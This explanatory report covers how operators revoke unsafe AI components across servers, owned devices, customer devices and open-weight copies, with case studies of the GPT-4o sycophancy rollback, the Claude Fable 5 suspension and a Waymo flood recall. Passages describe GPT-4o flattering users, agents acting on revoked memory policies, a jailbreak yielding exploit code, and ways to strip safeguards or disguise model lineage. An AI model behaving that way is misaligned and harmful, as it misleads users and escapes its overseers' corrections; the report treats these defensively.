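# Revoking unsafe AI software across a fleet, and proving that the revocation took effect

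## What revoking deployed AI software involves

Revoking AI software that is already in use means ending its permission or ability to run. For example, a company might train a model to read road signs from camera images. It runs the model on its own servers, where other firms send it pictures. A carmaker has installed the same model in cars that now belong to customers. The company has also posted the model's files online, where strangers have downloaded them. An engineer then finds that version 4.2 of the model, the one in all three places, reads some temporary 30 speed limit signs at roadworks as 80. No single command can revoke every copy. The company can stop the model on its servers within minutes, but the cars need a replacement file, and some are parked in underground garages with no signal. The company does not know who downloaded the posted files.

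### Terms

A component is any part of an AI system that someone can replace separately. Components include a model's weights (the numbers set by training), an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves), a prompt (standing instructions in ordinary language), a filter that checks inputs or outputs, a browser extension, and a whole driving system. The fleet is every device, server or installation that runs the component, whoever owns it. In the example, the fleet includes the strangers' computers, so the company cannot count the machines in it.

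The operator is the organisation that can issue updates or orders to all or part of the fleet. The carmaker is the operator for the cars. If a hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the hospital is the operator of that copy, not the developer.

Revocation covers any technical means of stopping a deployed component, such as deleting the file, cancelling the key that unlocks it, or blocking it at start-up. The version the operator has revoked, here 4.2, is called the withdrawn version. Rollback means replacing it with an earlier one, here 4.1. For a sign reader, that may just mean swapping one file for another. For an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using other software, the old file may no longer be compatible with the rest of the system. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what a complete recovery may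 need, including the earlier configuration, the matching versions of tools and interfaces, and a snapshot of the agent's memory if the newer version changed it. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, and the paper advises identifying them before switching the new version on.

Withdrawal and recall differ in how far they extend. Withdrawal ends further supply. The company takes the files off its download page, or the carmaker stops installing 4.2 at the factory, but nothing changes in cars already sold. Recall means getting back, taking out of service or disabling what users already have. The EU's AI Act makes much the same distinction in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, though its "operator" also includes importers and distributors. When a model runs on a company's own servers, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same, because the company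 supplies the model anew with every answer. When strangers already have the files, the company can easily stop supplying them but mostly can't recall the existing copies.

### Hashes, signatures, over-the-air updates and telemetry

Four pieces of ordinary software engineering recur in almost every revocation.

A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a program computes from the entire contents of a file. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, compares a hash to a fingerprint because nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same one. Even a weights file of many gigabytes has a hash that fits on one line, and an operator can use it to specify exactly which file must not run.

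A digital signature ties a file to its publisher. The publisher computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Because a model usually consists of several files, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file (weights, configuration and so on) and puts one signature over the whole list. NVIDIA signs each version of its models this way, and IBM publishes commands that users can run to check a downloaded model against IBM's signature.

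A valid signature is evidence that the publisher signed the files and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the software is safe. Version 4.2 had a valid signature when the engineer found the fault, and that signature will still be valid years later, so a device that checks only the signature will keep accepting the withdrawn version.

BSI's *Over-the-air (OTA)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines the term as a wireless transmission that often delivers software, firmware or configuration changes. In the example, a car downloads the 4.1 files over the mobile network, checks the signature, stores the files and loads them the next time it starts. Smith points out in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls* that the term describes how an update is delivered but not why it is sent, since some wireless updates are safety recalls and others merely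 add features. He calls a wireless recall "virtual" to distinguish it from one that brings the car to a workshop.

Telemetry travels in the other direction, from the device to the operator. The US Geological Survey defines it as collecting data at remote points and transmitting it automatically to receiving equipment. A car's telemetry might consist of the hash of the model file the car has loaded and the time it did so. Such a report is only as trustworthy as the software that produces it, so some operators ask for attestation, a signed report rooted in the device's hardware.

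### Four degrees of control

How much of this machinery an operator can use depends on where the component runs and who owns the machine.

An operator can control nearly everything about software that runs on its own servers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit request rates, cut off particular users, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Users hold no copy, so a fix reaches all of them at once. The operator can also check what it has done, because its machines record which file each process has loaded and which requests that process has answered.

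Most writing about shutting down advanced models assumes this setting. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes responses ranging from blocking single users to destroying the model, and says that these apply only where the developer or another upstream party controls access. One of its main recommendations is to keep that control, and it warns in particular about business partners who have access to the weights. A model that its developer thinks of as hosted may also be in a partner's data centre, where someone else has to carry out an order to revoke it.

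**Devices the operator owns.** A robotaxi company or a warehouse operator with its own robots has the same authority over its machines as over its servers, so it doesn't need a customer's consent. It isn't guaranteed a connection to every machine, but as a last resort it can send a technician.

*A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) is the closest thing to a standard account of the mechanics. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. The architecture is for small connected devices, but its parts also apply to AI software. A program called a status tracker, which runs partly on the device and partly on a server, tells the device that a new version exists, reports what the device has installed, and can start the update remotely. The device can check for updates at intervals,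 but then it learns of a revocation only at its next check. Alternatively, the server can push the notice to the device, which is faster but works only if the server can reach the device at that moment. Once the update is under way, the tracker shows the operator which devices have received it and which are still pending.

So the operator of owned devices has an incomplete list. It knows that a particular robot exists and who is supposed to have it, but may not know what software the robot has been running in the last few days.

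**Devices that customers own.** The technical machinery can be the same as for devices the operator owns, but the operator may not be free to do as much without asking. Moran and colleagues assume that customers may own the devices while a separate device operator manages them from day to day. They expect devices such as connected sensors to update without anyone's involvement, but say that updates to other devices should take account of the user's preferences and consent. A car owner can postpone an update. A phone owner can often refuse it, or turn off the reports that would have shown the refusal. Owners also sell devices, lend them, and leave them in drawers.

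A longer chain of companies also delays updates. In this architecture, the software's developer cannot start an update directly, for security reasons. It gives the new version to the device operator, who decides whether and when to deploy it. The company that trained the sign reader would have to persuade the carmaker to send out version 4.1, and the carmaker might want to retest it or get it recertified first. The operator can observe only what customers' devices report while they are still reporting.

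Smith expects the completion rate of virtual recalls to approach 100 per cent because owners have to do so little. This forecast seems most plausible for new cars with a working data connection, and less so for devices whose owners have a reason to keep the old version.

**Copies that anyone may hold.** Once a developer publishes weights for download, it cannot control the copies people make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, states that there is no way to roll back all existing copies. The developer can take down its own download page, but people can still find the model where others have reposted it or kept it on disk. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone adopt it.

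Once a model's weights are released, the developer can neither control the copies nor see how they are changed or used. A holder can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or build it into an agent. Retraining or compressing the model changes its files, so the developer can no longer recognise them by their hash. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that releasing weights is irreversible, which makes precautions taken before release more important.

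Some indirect signals remain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests watching the modified versions that people host publicly, and inferring likely misuse from abuse of comparable hosted systems. Developers can also embed watermarks or fingerprints in a model to trace models derived from it, though these are harder to preserve when the holder controls the files. Such methods may show a developer that version 4.2 is still circulating, but they cannot identify everyone who has it, so nobody can say what fraction of the copies is gone.

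The four degrees describe how much control one organisation has over one copy, so all four can apply to the same file at once. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has complete control over that copy, while the developer that trained the model has none. If the developer wants that copy stopped, it has to find the hospital and ask it to stop running the model.

### Three claims about a revocation

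"We have revoked version 4.2" can mean at least three things: that the operator sent the order, that the withdrawn version no longer runs, or that the dangerous behaviour has stopped. Each needs its own evidence, because the version may still be running after the order is sent, and the behaviour may continue after the version stops running.

Suppose the carmaker has 40,000 cars running version 4.2. On Monday morning its server sends every car an order to go back to 4.1, and by noon the server's log shows 40,000 orders sent. But 1,500 of the cars are out of coverage and haven't received the order. Several thousand more have downloaded 4.1 but are still running 4.2, because they load a new model only when the driver next switches the car off and on. The claim that 4.2 no longer runs is therefore still false on Monday evening, but the carmaker can't tell that from the server's log.

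Suppose that three weeks later every car has restarted and is running 4.1, but some still show a limit of 80 at roadworks. While 4.2 was in use, it saved the limits it read to a stored map, and 4.1 uses that map whenever the camera's view is poor, so 4.2's errors persist after its removal. The same thing could happen if the fault were in the camera software, which both versions share. In that case, the carmaker would have revoked the wrong component.

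In experiments on AI agents, marking a stored entry as revoked recorded the decision but did not enforce it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examined systems that store an agent's notes and policies between tasks. On two of these systems, the researchers confirmed that an entry had been marked as revoked, but all nine models they tested still took unsafe actions, at rates between 15 and 60 per cent. The models could not tell from the text they were given which policy was current. Adding a filter reduced GPT-5.5's unsafe actions from 60 in 180 trials to none.

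Removing a version may not end the harm it caused, and the remaining harm is harder to measure, partly because it often lies outside the software. *AI Debris* (2026), on what failed AI systems leave behind, argues that biased decisions and workflows built around a system can outlast it. If a lender switches off a faulty credit model, the applicants it wrongly refused are still without their loans. On the technical side, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, says that a check on a deletion should look beyond the visible record for remaining influence, including in anything derived from the deleted item. Even a good check can support conclusions only about the places it covered.

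The dangerous behaviour can also stop while the withdrawn version is still running. If the roadworks finish in October, the complaints will stop too, and a carmaker that judges by complaints will think the revocation has worked, even though cars still running version 4.2 will misread the same signs when the roadworks resume in spring.

The company cannot make even the weakest of the three claims about copies that strangers hold, because it has no way to send an order to those copies. It can truthfully say that it has stopped supplying version 4.2 and has published a warning.

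## Finding every copy of the unsafe component

The carmaker needs a list of the copies it has to revoke before it can report that 97 per cent of its cars have stopped running version 4.2. It calculates every such percentage from that list, so the percentages are accurate only if the list is complete. If the list has 40,000 cars and omits another 2,000, the carmaker can report 100 per cent while 2,000 cars go on misreading signs.

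### Release logs and telemetry

The operator starts with its release log, which records when each version was built and where it went. Tesla identified the cars affected by a recall this way. The carmaker has to look up every release that contained version 4.2 of the sign reader, not just the first, because later updates may have included the same model. Suppose it finds 39,900 cars.

Telemetry then shows which version each car last reported. Of the 39,900 cars, 38,800 have reported running 4.2, and 1,100 have reported nothing since the release went out. Another 100 cars report 4.2 although the log doesn't show it being sent to them, because garages had fitted them with replacement computers that already contained it. All 40,000 belong on the list. The carmaker would miss the 1,100 silent cars if it used only telemetry, and the 100 repaired ones if it used only the log. Some of the silent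 cars may never have installed 4.2, but they must stay on the list until the carmaker has evidence of what they are running.

Neither record covers products that another firm has built the model into. To find those copies, the operator needs a list of what each product contains.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. An operator that has one for every product it uses, including products from suppliers, can search them all for the faulty model. Two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI models.

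CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software-security foundation. Its current version, 1.7, is a formal standard, defined in Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). Version 2.0 is due in autumn 2026, according to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*. SPDX is a Linux Foundation project. It released a first candidate of version 3.1 for testing in January 2026, but SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) listed no final release by mid-October, so 3.0.1 remains the version to use.

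The field names below come mostly from OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0* and SPDX's *RelationshipType*, a list of the links an SPDX record can express. The name of the SPDX hash field appears in working notes by SPDX's technical team.

| What the operator looks up | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the component is a model | `type`, set to `machine-learning-model` | `AIPackage` |
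| Which model and version it is | `name`, `version`, `purl` | `packageVersion`, `packageUrl`, `downloadLocation` |
| The hash of the file | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` |
| The model's parent | `pedigree`, under `ancestors` | `descendantOf` |
| Known offspring and copies | `pedigree`, under `descendants` | `ancestorOf`, `hasVariant`, `copiedTo` |

The `purl`, or package URL, is a standard identifier that gives the site, the owner, the model's name and a commit hash. The commit hash identifies one exact state of the repository that holds the files. Adding a file's name to the end of the `purl` identifies a single file. An operator searching its disks for a weights file also needs that file's own hash, because hashing the file does not produce the commit hash.

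Finding a model's parent is easier than finding its descendants. A CycloneDX record can list only the descendants known when it was written, and people usually make them later. The operator therefore has to search other models' records for any that list the faulty model as an ancestor, then repeat the search for each model found. Even a record that lists the parent may not identify which version was used. In the guide's example of a fine-tuned Llama model, the parent's `purl` has no commit hash. If only one version of that parent were faulty, an operator could not tell from the record whether the child came from it.

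CycloneDX also lets an author mark a list of contents as "complete". In the guide's example, this means that the author has declared every file in the model's repository; it does not cover copies elsewhere. In 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and 17 other organisations issued new minimum contents for these records. They raise the number of required fields from seven to 17, include component hashes and apply to AI systems. They are not legally binding and include no test for missing components, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*.

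Often there is no searchable record of which model another was derived from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, document no parent. The site's field for the parent is optional, and nobody verifies it. Pitloom, a new tool, writes SPDX records automatically from the metadata in model files, but it can't supply a model's origin if the file's creator never recorded it.

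### Why names and hashes miss descendants

A search by name can miss copies of a model, because anyone who copies it can rename it. Version labels are also unreliable. On Hugging Face, a "version" may be a branch such as "main", which refers to the newest files, so two teams that both run "main" may have different models if they downloaded it at different times.

A hash has the opposite weakness. It changes completely when a single byte of the file changes, even if the model behaves almost exactly as before. Quantising a model, which stores its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, therefore changes its hash. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a quantised copy of Mistral-7B, an openly available language model, with the original. On a scale where 1 means the two sets of weights point in the same direction, the pair scored 0.998, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored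 0.003. A search for the original's hash would find neither the quantised copy nor the unrelated model.

Suppose a hospital group downloads a language model to draft instructions for patients going home. A pharmacist then finds that it doubles the dose of a liquid painkiller for infants. The IT department removes the original, but other departments and suppliers have already derived twelve other models from it, which remain on servers across the group.

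| Descendant | Number | Same hash as the original | Parent on record | Gives the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed copy, otherwise unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Quantised copies | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Copy repackaged in another file format | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned versions, trained further on a department's own letters | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Quantised copy of a fine-tuned version | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
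| Merge, which averages the weights with those of another model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distilled model, a new model trained on the original's answers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** | **1** | **4** | **10** |

A search by hash finds only the renamed copy. The IT department deletes it and correctly reports that it has removed every copy it found, but nine models still give the wrong dose. A search of the records finds four more descendants and misses seven.

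Filling in the last column requires testing each model, because a search can show that a model descends from a faulty one but not whether it still has the fault. The children's ward had fine-tuned its version on corrected doses, which happened to remove the fault, and in the merged model, the other model's weights outweighed it.

### Tracing lineage from the weights

If nobody has recorded a model's parent, an operator can compare the model's weights with those of a suspected parent. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a descendant's weights stay close to its parent's. Several research groups published methods for this in 2026 and reported high accuracy.

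Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, estimates the probability that a model derives from a known base model. For a model whose files take up about 15 gigabytes, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes from chosen positions. It compares this sample with samples from known base models using four measures, including how widely the weights vary in each layer and how closely individual weights match. In a test on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent, it picked the right parent each time, and it produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

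These numbers are small enough that a tool that missed one descendant in ten would still find all 13 about a quarter of the time. The test also deliberately left out two harder models. The tool found no match for the first, which its makers had enlarged from 32 layers to 48. The second was a quantised copy in a tightly packed format, and the tool ranked its true parent first but returned no verdict.

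*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) also uses only the models' weights. In its benchmarks, every descendant that had been fine-tuned, quantised, pruned (stripped of less important weights) or had an adapter folded into its weights scored higher than every unrelated model. The method also correctly sorted ten public models of the LLaMA-2 type into three related and seven unrelated ones. The main similarity score in *Who Built This Model?* (2026) stayed between 0.999 and 1.000 after quantising, pruning and merging.

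Comparing weights fails to link a distilled model to the model whose answers it was trained on. Thakur and Khoury's score classes distilled models as unrelated, and Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation invisible to any comparison of weights. *Who Built This Model?* reports that its score survives distillation, but its test used a model that DeepSeek had built by training an existing Qwen model on the answers of a larger one. The score linked the result to the Qwen model whose weights it started from, not to the larger model. If the larger model had been the faulty one, a comparison of weights would have given no warning.

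Merged models raise a further question, which is how much of the faulty parent they contain. Most merging methods come close to taking a weighted average, so if y is a sample of the merged model's weights and x₁, x₂ and so on are samples from its parents at the same positions, then

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where the α's add up to 1.

Fitting the α's estimates each parent model's share of the merge. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, Bin Adil and Aamir obtained 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The fit works only if the operator already knows which parents to try. The operator also can't tell from a share of 0.37 whether the merged model inherited a particular fault.

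An operator using such a tool for a revocation should change the tool's settings. Bin Adil and Aamir built theirs for disputes over who copied whose model, where the worst mistake is a false accusation, so it names a parent only at a probability of 0.90 or more and will miss some descendants. For the hospital, a false alarm means an afternoon of testing, whereas a missed descendant may lead to an overdose. The hospital would do better to test every model above 0.50, which the tool labels as suggestive, and every model on which the tool gives no verdict.

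With those settings the hospital might find eleven of the twelve descendants, all but the distilled one, but only if it can read their files. If a supplier runs a descendant on its own servers and sells access to the answers, the hospital has no weights to compare. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a way to check a reported family tree with less than full access, but the method still needs some access to the model's internals. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also alter the weights to defeat the comparison, and researchers have published attacks that do this.

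### Caches, backups, standby servers, images and resellers

Exact copies can escape the list too, usually because they aren't running when the operator draws it up.

Software that downloads a model often caches the files on the local disk to avoid downloading them again. If the operator removes an unsafe model from the central store, a server with a cached copy may keep loading it without contacting the store. A process that has already loaded the model into memory can keep answering even after someone deletes the file. Some services also cache answers, so a user may receive the unsafe model's answer after the model itself is gone.

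A backup made before the revocation contains the withdrawn version, and restoring it after a disk failure brings that version back. A hash search may miss the file because the backup program has compressed or encrypted it together with thousands of others. The operator has to unpack the archive before searching it, or infer its contents from its date.

Standby servers take over when the main servers fail, and until then they may receive no requests. An operator that uses request logs to list the servers running the unsafe version, 4.2, will miss them. If the main servers fail a month after the revocation, users will be back on version 4.2 within seconds.

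**Old system images** can bring the unsafe component back. An image is a stored copy of all the software on a machine, which an operator can use to start new machines. Cloud services often start them automatically when demand rises. If the image still contains version 4.2, the operator can clean all 50 running servers and then find 20 new faulty ones after the next busy hour. Cars and phones have a similar problem if a factory reset reinstalls their original software, and so do the spare computers on the garage's shelf.

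A cloud reseller may offer the model under its own product name, from its own account, to customers the developer has never heard of. The reseller may appear in the developer's logs as one large customer when there are hundreds of installations. The developer can get the real number only from the reseller, ideally under a contract they signed before anything went wrong.

One stored image can start any number of servers, so an operator that overlooks it will have to revoke the same version again. Images and backups serve no users, however, so they don't fit in a count of running copies. A practical solution is to keep two lists, one of running copies and one of everything that could restore them, and to close the case only when both are clear. Nobody can compile either list for public downloads, which a later section covers.

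### Completeness over discovered descendants

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* surveys agents that rewrite their own notes, skills and workflows as they work. Finding every copy is hardest in these agents because one bad entry can pass into a summary, a search index, a reusable skill and another agent's plan. In SkillJack, one of the attacks the paper lists, a skill remained after the record it came from was deleted.

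The survey argues that an operator can measure the completeness of a rollback only over the descendants that someone has discovered. The operator reconstructs the list of descendants from the storage it can open, records of what derived from what, and traces of what the agent used. Any later check on deletions should use this same list rather than a new one. The survey also advises quarantining the bad item and recording its lineage before deleting anything, since a hasty deletion can destroy the evidence that leads to the other copies. It found little evidence on repairing descendants in the several hundred papers it covers.

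The consequence for percentages is a matter of arithmetic:

share of faulty copies revoked = (revoked ÷ found) × (found ÷ existing).

The operator knows the first fraction and usually reports it, but doesn't know the second. After the hospital's search by hash, the first fraction was 100 per cent (1 out of 1), while the second was only 10 per cent (1 out of 10).

Reporting only the first fraction also rewards a poor search. If the hospital searches harder and finds four more faulty models, its figure drops from 100 per cent to 20, although patients are no worse off and the IT department now knows what to remove. Readers should ask how many copies the figure covers and whether that number has grown since the last report.

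An operator can roughly estimate the second fraction by planting its own copies. The hospital might hide 20 harmless, marked descendants on its servers, some renamed, some quantised and some inside backups, then ask a team that doesn't know their locations to run the search. If the team finds 15, the search probably misses a good many real copies too. The result applies only to the kinds of copy the hospital planted.

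According to the survey, a claim of recovery should state which descendants the operator repaired and tested, which it could not reach, and what remains uncertain. The hospital could report that it searched all its servers and the backups since March, found eleven descendants, removed the nine that gave the wrong dose, and could not inspect the models that two suppliers run for it. That report would meet the standard, but the hospital could not claim that the model is gone.

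## Choosing how much to switch off

Once the hospital knows which of its models double the infant dose, it has to decide what to switch off that afternoon. Suspending them all would stop the wrong doses, but nurses would have to write several hundred letters a day by hand, nearly all for patients who aren't infants and don't take that painkiller. Switching off less would keep most of the service running but might let a few wrong doses through.

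### The range of measures

The table lists the measures roughly from least to most disruptive for users. The times are typical for a model on the operator's own servers.

| Measure | In the hospital | How soon it works | Side effects | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a user or a use | The children's ward loses access | Minutes | The ward loses harmless uses too | Other wards that treat infants |
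| Change the system prompt (the standing instructions) | A new line tells the model never to state a dose for an infant | Minutes to hours | Unrelated answers may change | Any request where the model ignores the line |
| Add a filter | A program holds back drafts that mention an infant and the painkiller | Minutes for a simple rule, weeks for a trained classifier | The program also holds back harmless drafts | Wordings the filter misses |
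| Disable one feature | The model stops writing the medicines part of the letter | Minutes, if someone built the switch beforehand | Nurses write that part for every patient | The same fault in other features |
| Narrow the conditions of operation | The model runs only while a pharmacist is on duty to check its drafts | Hours | No service at night | Errors the pharmacist overlooks |
| Roll back the version | Last month's version returns | Hours to a day or more | Improvements disappear and old faults return | Faults that both versions share |
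| Suspend the model | Staff write every letter by hand | Minutes to hours | Everyone loses the whole service | Copies elsewhere, and agents that keep working after their access ends |

O'Brien and colleagues drew up an early version of this list in 2023, when they could find very little public work on what to do about a dangerous model after its release. They sorted the measures into five categories: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown. Their "shutdown" goes further than suspension and includes cutting power to the servers, destroying the model, and barring its return until an independent review approves.

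The table omits limits on frequency because they reduce a hazard without removing it. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company learns that people are using agents built on its model to destabilise a small country's government. The company cuts the number of prompts it accepts per hour, which stalls such agents a few minutes into each hour, but exempts customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services. This helps when the harm grows with volume, but it would not help the hospital, where one wrong letter can injure a child.

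*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restates the categories as a spectrum of measures that a developer can combine, and adds that they depend on continuous logging and on thresholds set in advance. Some measures that have since come into use are missing from the 2023 list or barely mentioned in it. The list has no entry for changing the system prompt, and it mentions rollback mainly as a fallback for customers who cannot do without the service. It also omits limits on the weather and roads in which a machine may operate, which are important for robotaxis.

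*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) catalogues twenty controls that act while a model is answering rather than during training. They include monitoring, enforcement and ways to verify what a provider is running. Ansari counts fifteen that rest on technology a major provider already uses commercially. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Ansari finds that the controls hold up only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not especially skilled attackers. Anyone who can retrain the model can remove the controls built into it, though controls on the surrounding platform may survive.

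A narrow measure also needs a boundary that the operator can enforce. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' cases, attackers find ways round a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers limiting access to trusted customers, but the attackers are skilled enough to break into those customers' accounts, so it removes the model for everyone.

### The GPT-4o rollback

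In April 2025 OpenAI applied two measures, one after the other, to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, because an update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI published a timeline and an explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

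OpenAI changed the prompt first because that was quick. An operator can replace a prompt without loading a different model, and can restore the old text if the new one makes things worse. A rollback replaces the model itself while people are using it, and OpenAI said it took a day to do this to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Without the new prompt, people whose conversations had not yet moved to the old version would have kept getting fully sycophantic responses for up to another day.

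The new prompt could discourage sycophancy but not remove it, because the tendency came from training and remained in the weights. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI said only that the prompt reduced much of the harm, and it gave no measurement. The rollback removed the faulty weights, along with any improvements the update had made to the model's use of memory and newer data.

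OpenAI spent more time noticing the fault than removing it. Before the release, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, a small group of trial users liked it, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy, so OpenAI released it. A rollback twice as fast would have saved half a day, while a sycophancy test with a failing score agreed in advance might have prevented the release.

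### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a restriction aimed at some users became a suspension for all users. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive computer security work.

Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the letter did not itself require a general shutdown.

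Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was removing both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where someone is, but the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Blocking Americans broke no rule, whereas serving even one foreign national would have violated the order, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that criminal charges were possible.

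O'Brien and colleagues had warned that a developer must know who its users are to restrict their access, which is hard when they reach the model through someone else's product. Even a list of verified American companies would not have solved the problem that evening, because those companies employ foreigners.

#### Two accounts of the hazard

The government's account gives few details. RedState, a conservative news site, reports in *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) that an administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards, and that Anthropic had earlier refused a request to pause the release. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination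 of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he placed responsibility for assessing models with the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used a prompting technique to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says it gave the same tasks to less capable models. Several, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get.

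If those tests are right, suspending Fable 5 did little to reduce this hazard. But the tests are Anthropic's own and cover only one reported technique, so the government may have been worried about something broader. Just Security noted after the order that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. According to the Harvard Law Review, Bloomberg obtained and printed the letter on 16 June, but Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Without the department's evaluation, an outsider cannot tell whether the two sides disagreed about the evidence or about how much risk to accept.

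#### How access returned

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

It came back with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. But the classifier interferes more often with ordinary coding and debugging.

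If a filter stopped 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Such a filter therefore works better when the operator also blocks accounts that repeatedly trigger it. Anthropic adds that what does get through may lack the detail an attacker would need.

Access through cloud resellers was slower to return. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Fable 5 on their own platforms, and when Anthropic reopened the model on its own services, it promised only to restore it on those platforms as quickly as possible. Anthropic did not say in either statement how soon the platforms had stopped serving the model on 12 June. Mayer Brown describes extending export controls to model access as unprecedented and a source of uncertainty for cloud companies. A reseller's contract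 should also specify which company cuts off which customers, and who confirms the cutoff.

### Waymo's flooded-road recall

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive because it had no fix to install. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, slowed down and drove in. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, its cars on faster roads may slow but not stop for water they can't cross. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles produced as far back as March 2022, so rolling back to a recent software version would probably not have helped.

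The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its whole fleet from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The filing lists these limits as the interim remedy, with the final remedy still in development and no date for it.

The limits were meant to keep cars away from deep water and did not change what a car does when it meets it, so they worked only as well as Waymo could predict floods. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo drove into a flooded street and got stuck. It reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any alert, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo told AJC (2026), Atlanta's newspaper, that such alerts are only one of the inputs to its weather monitoring. It did not answer when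 the paper asked what a car would do about a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main. A passenger told the paper that her taxi had tried to pull over for safety, entered a flooded church car park and got stuck.

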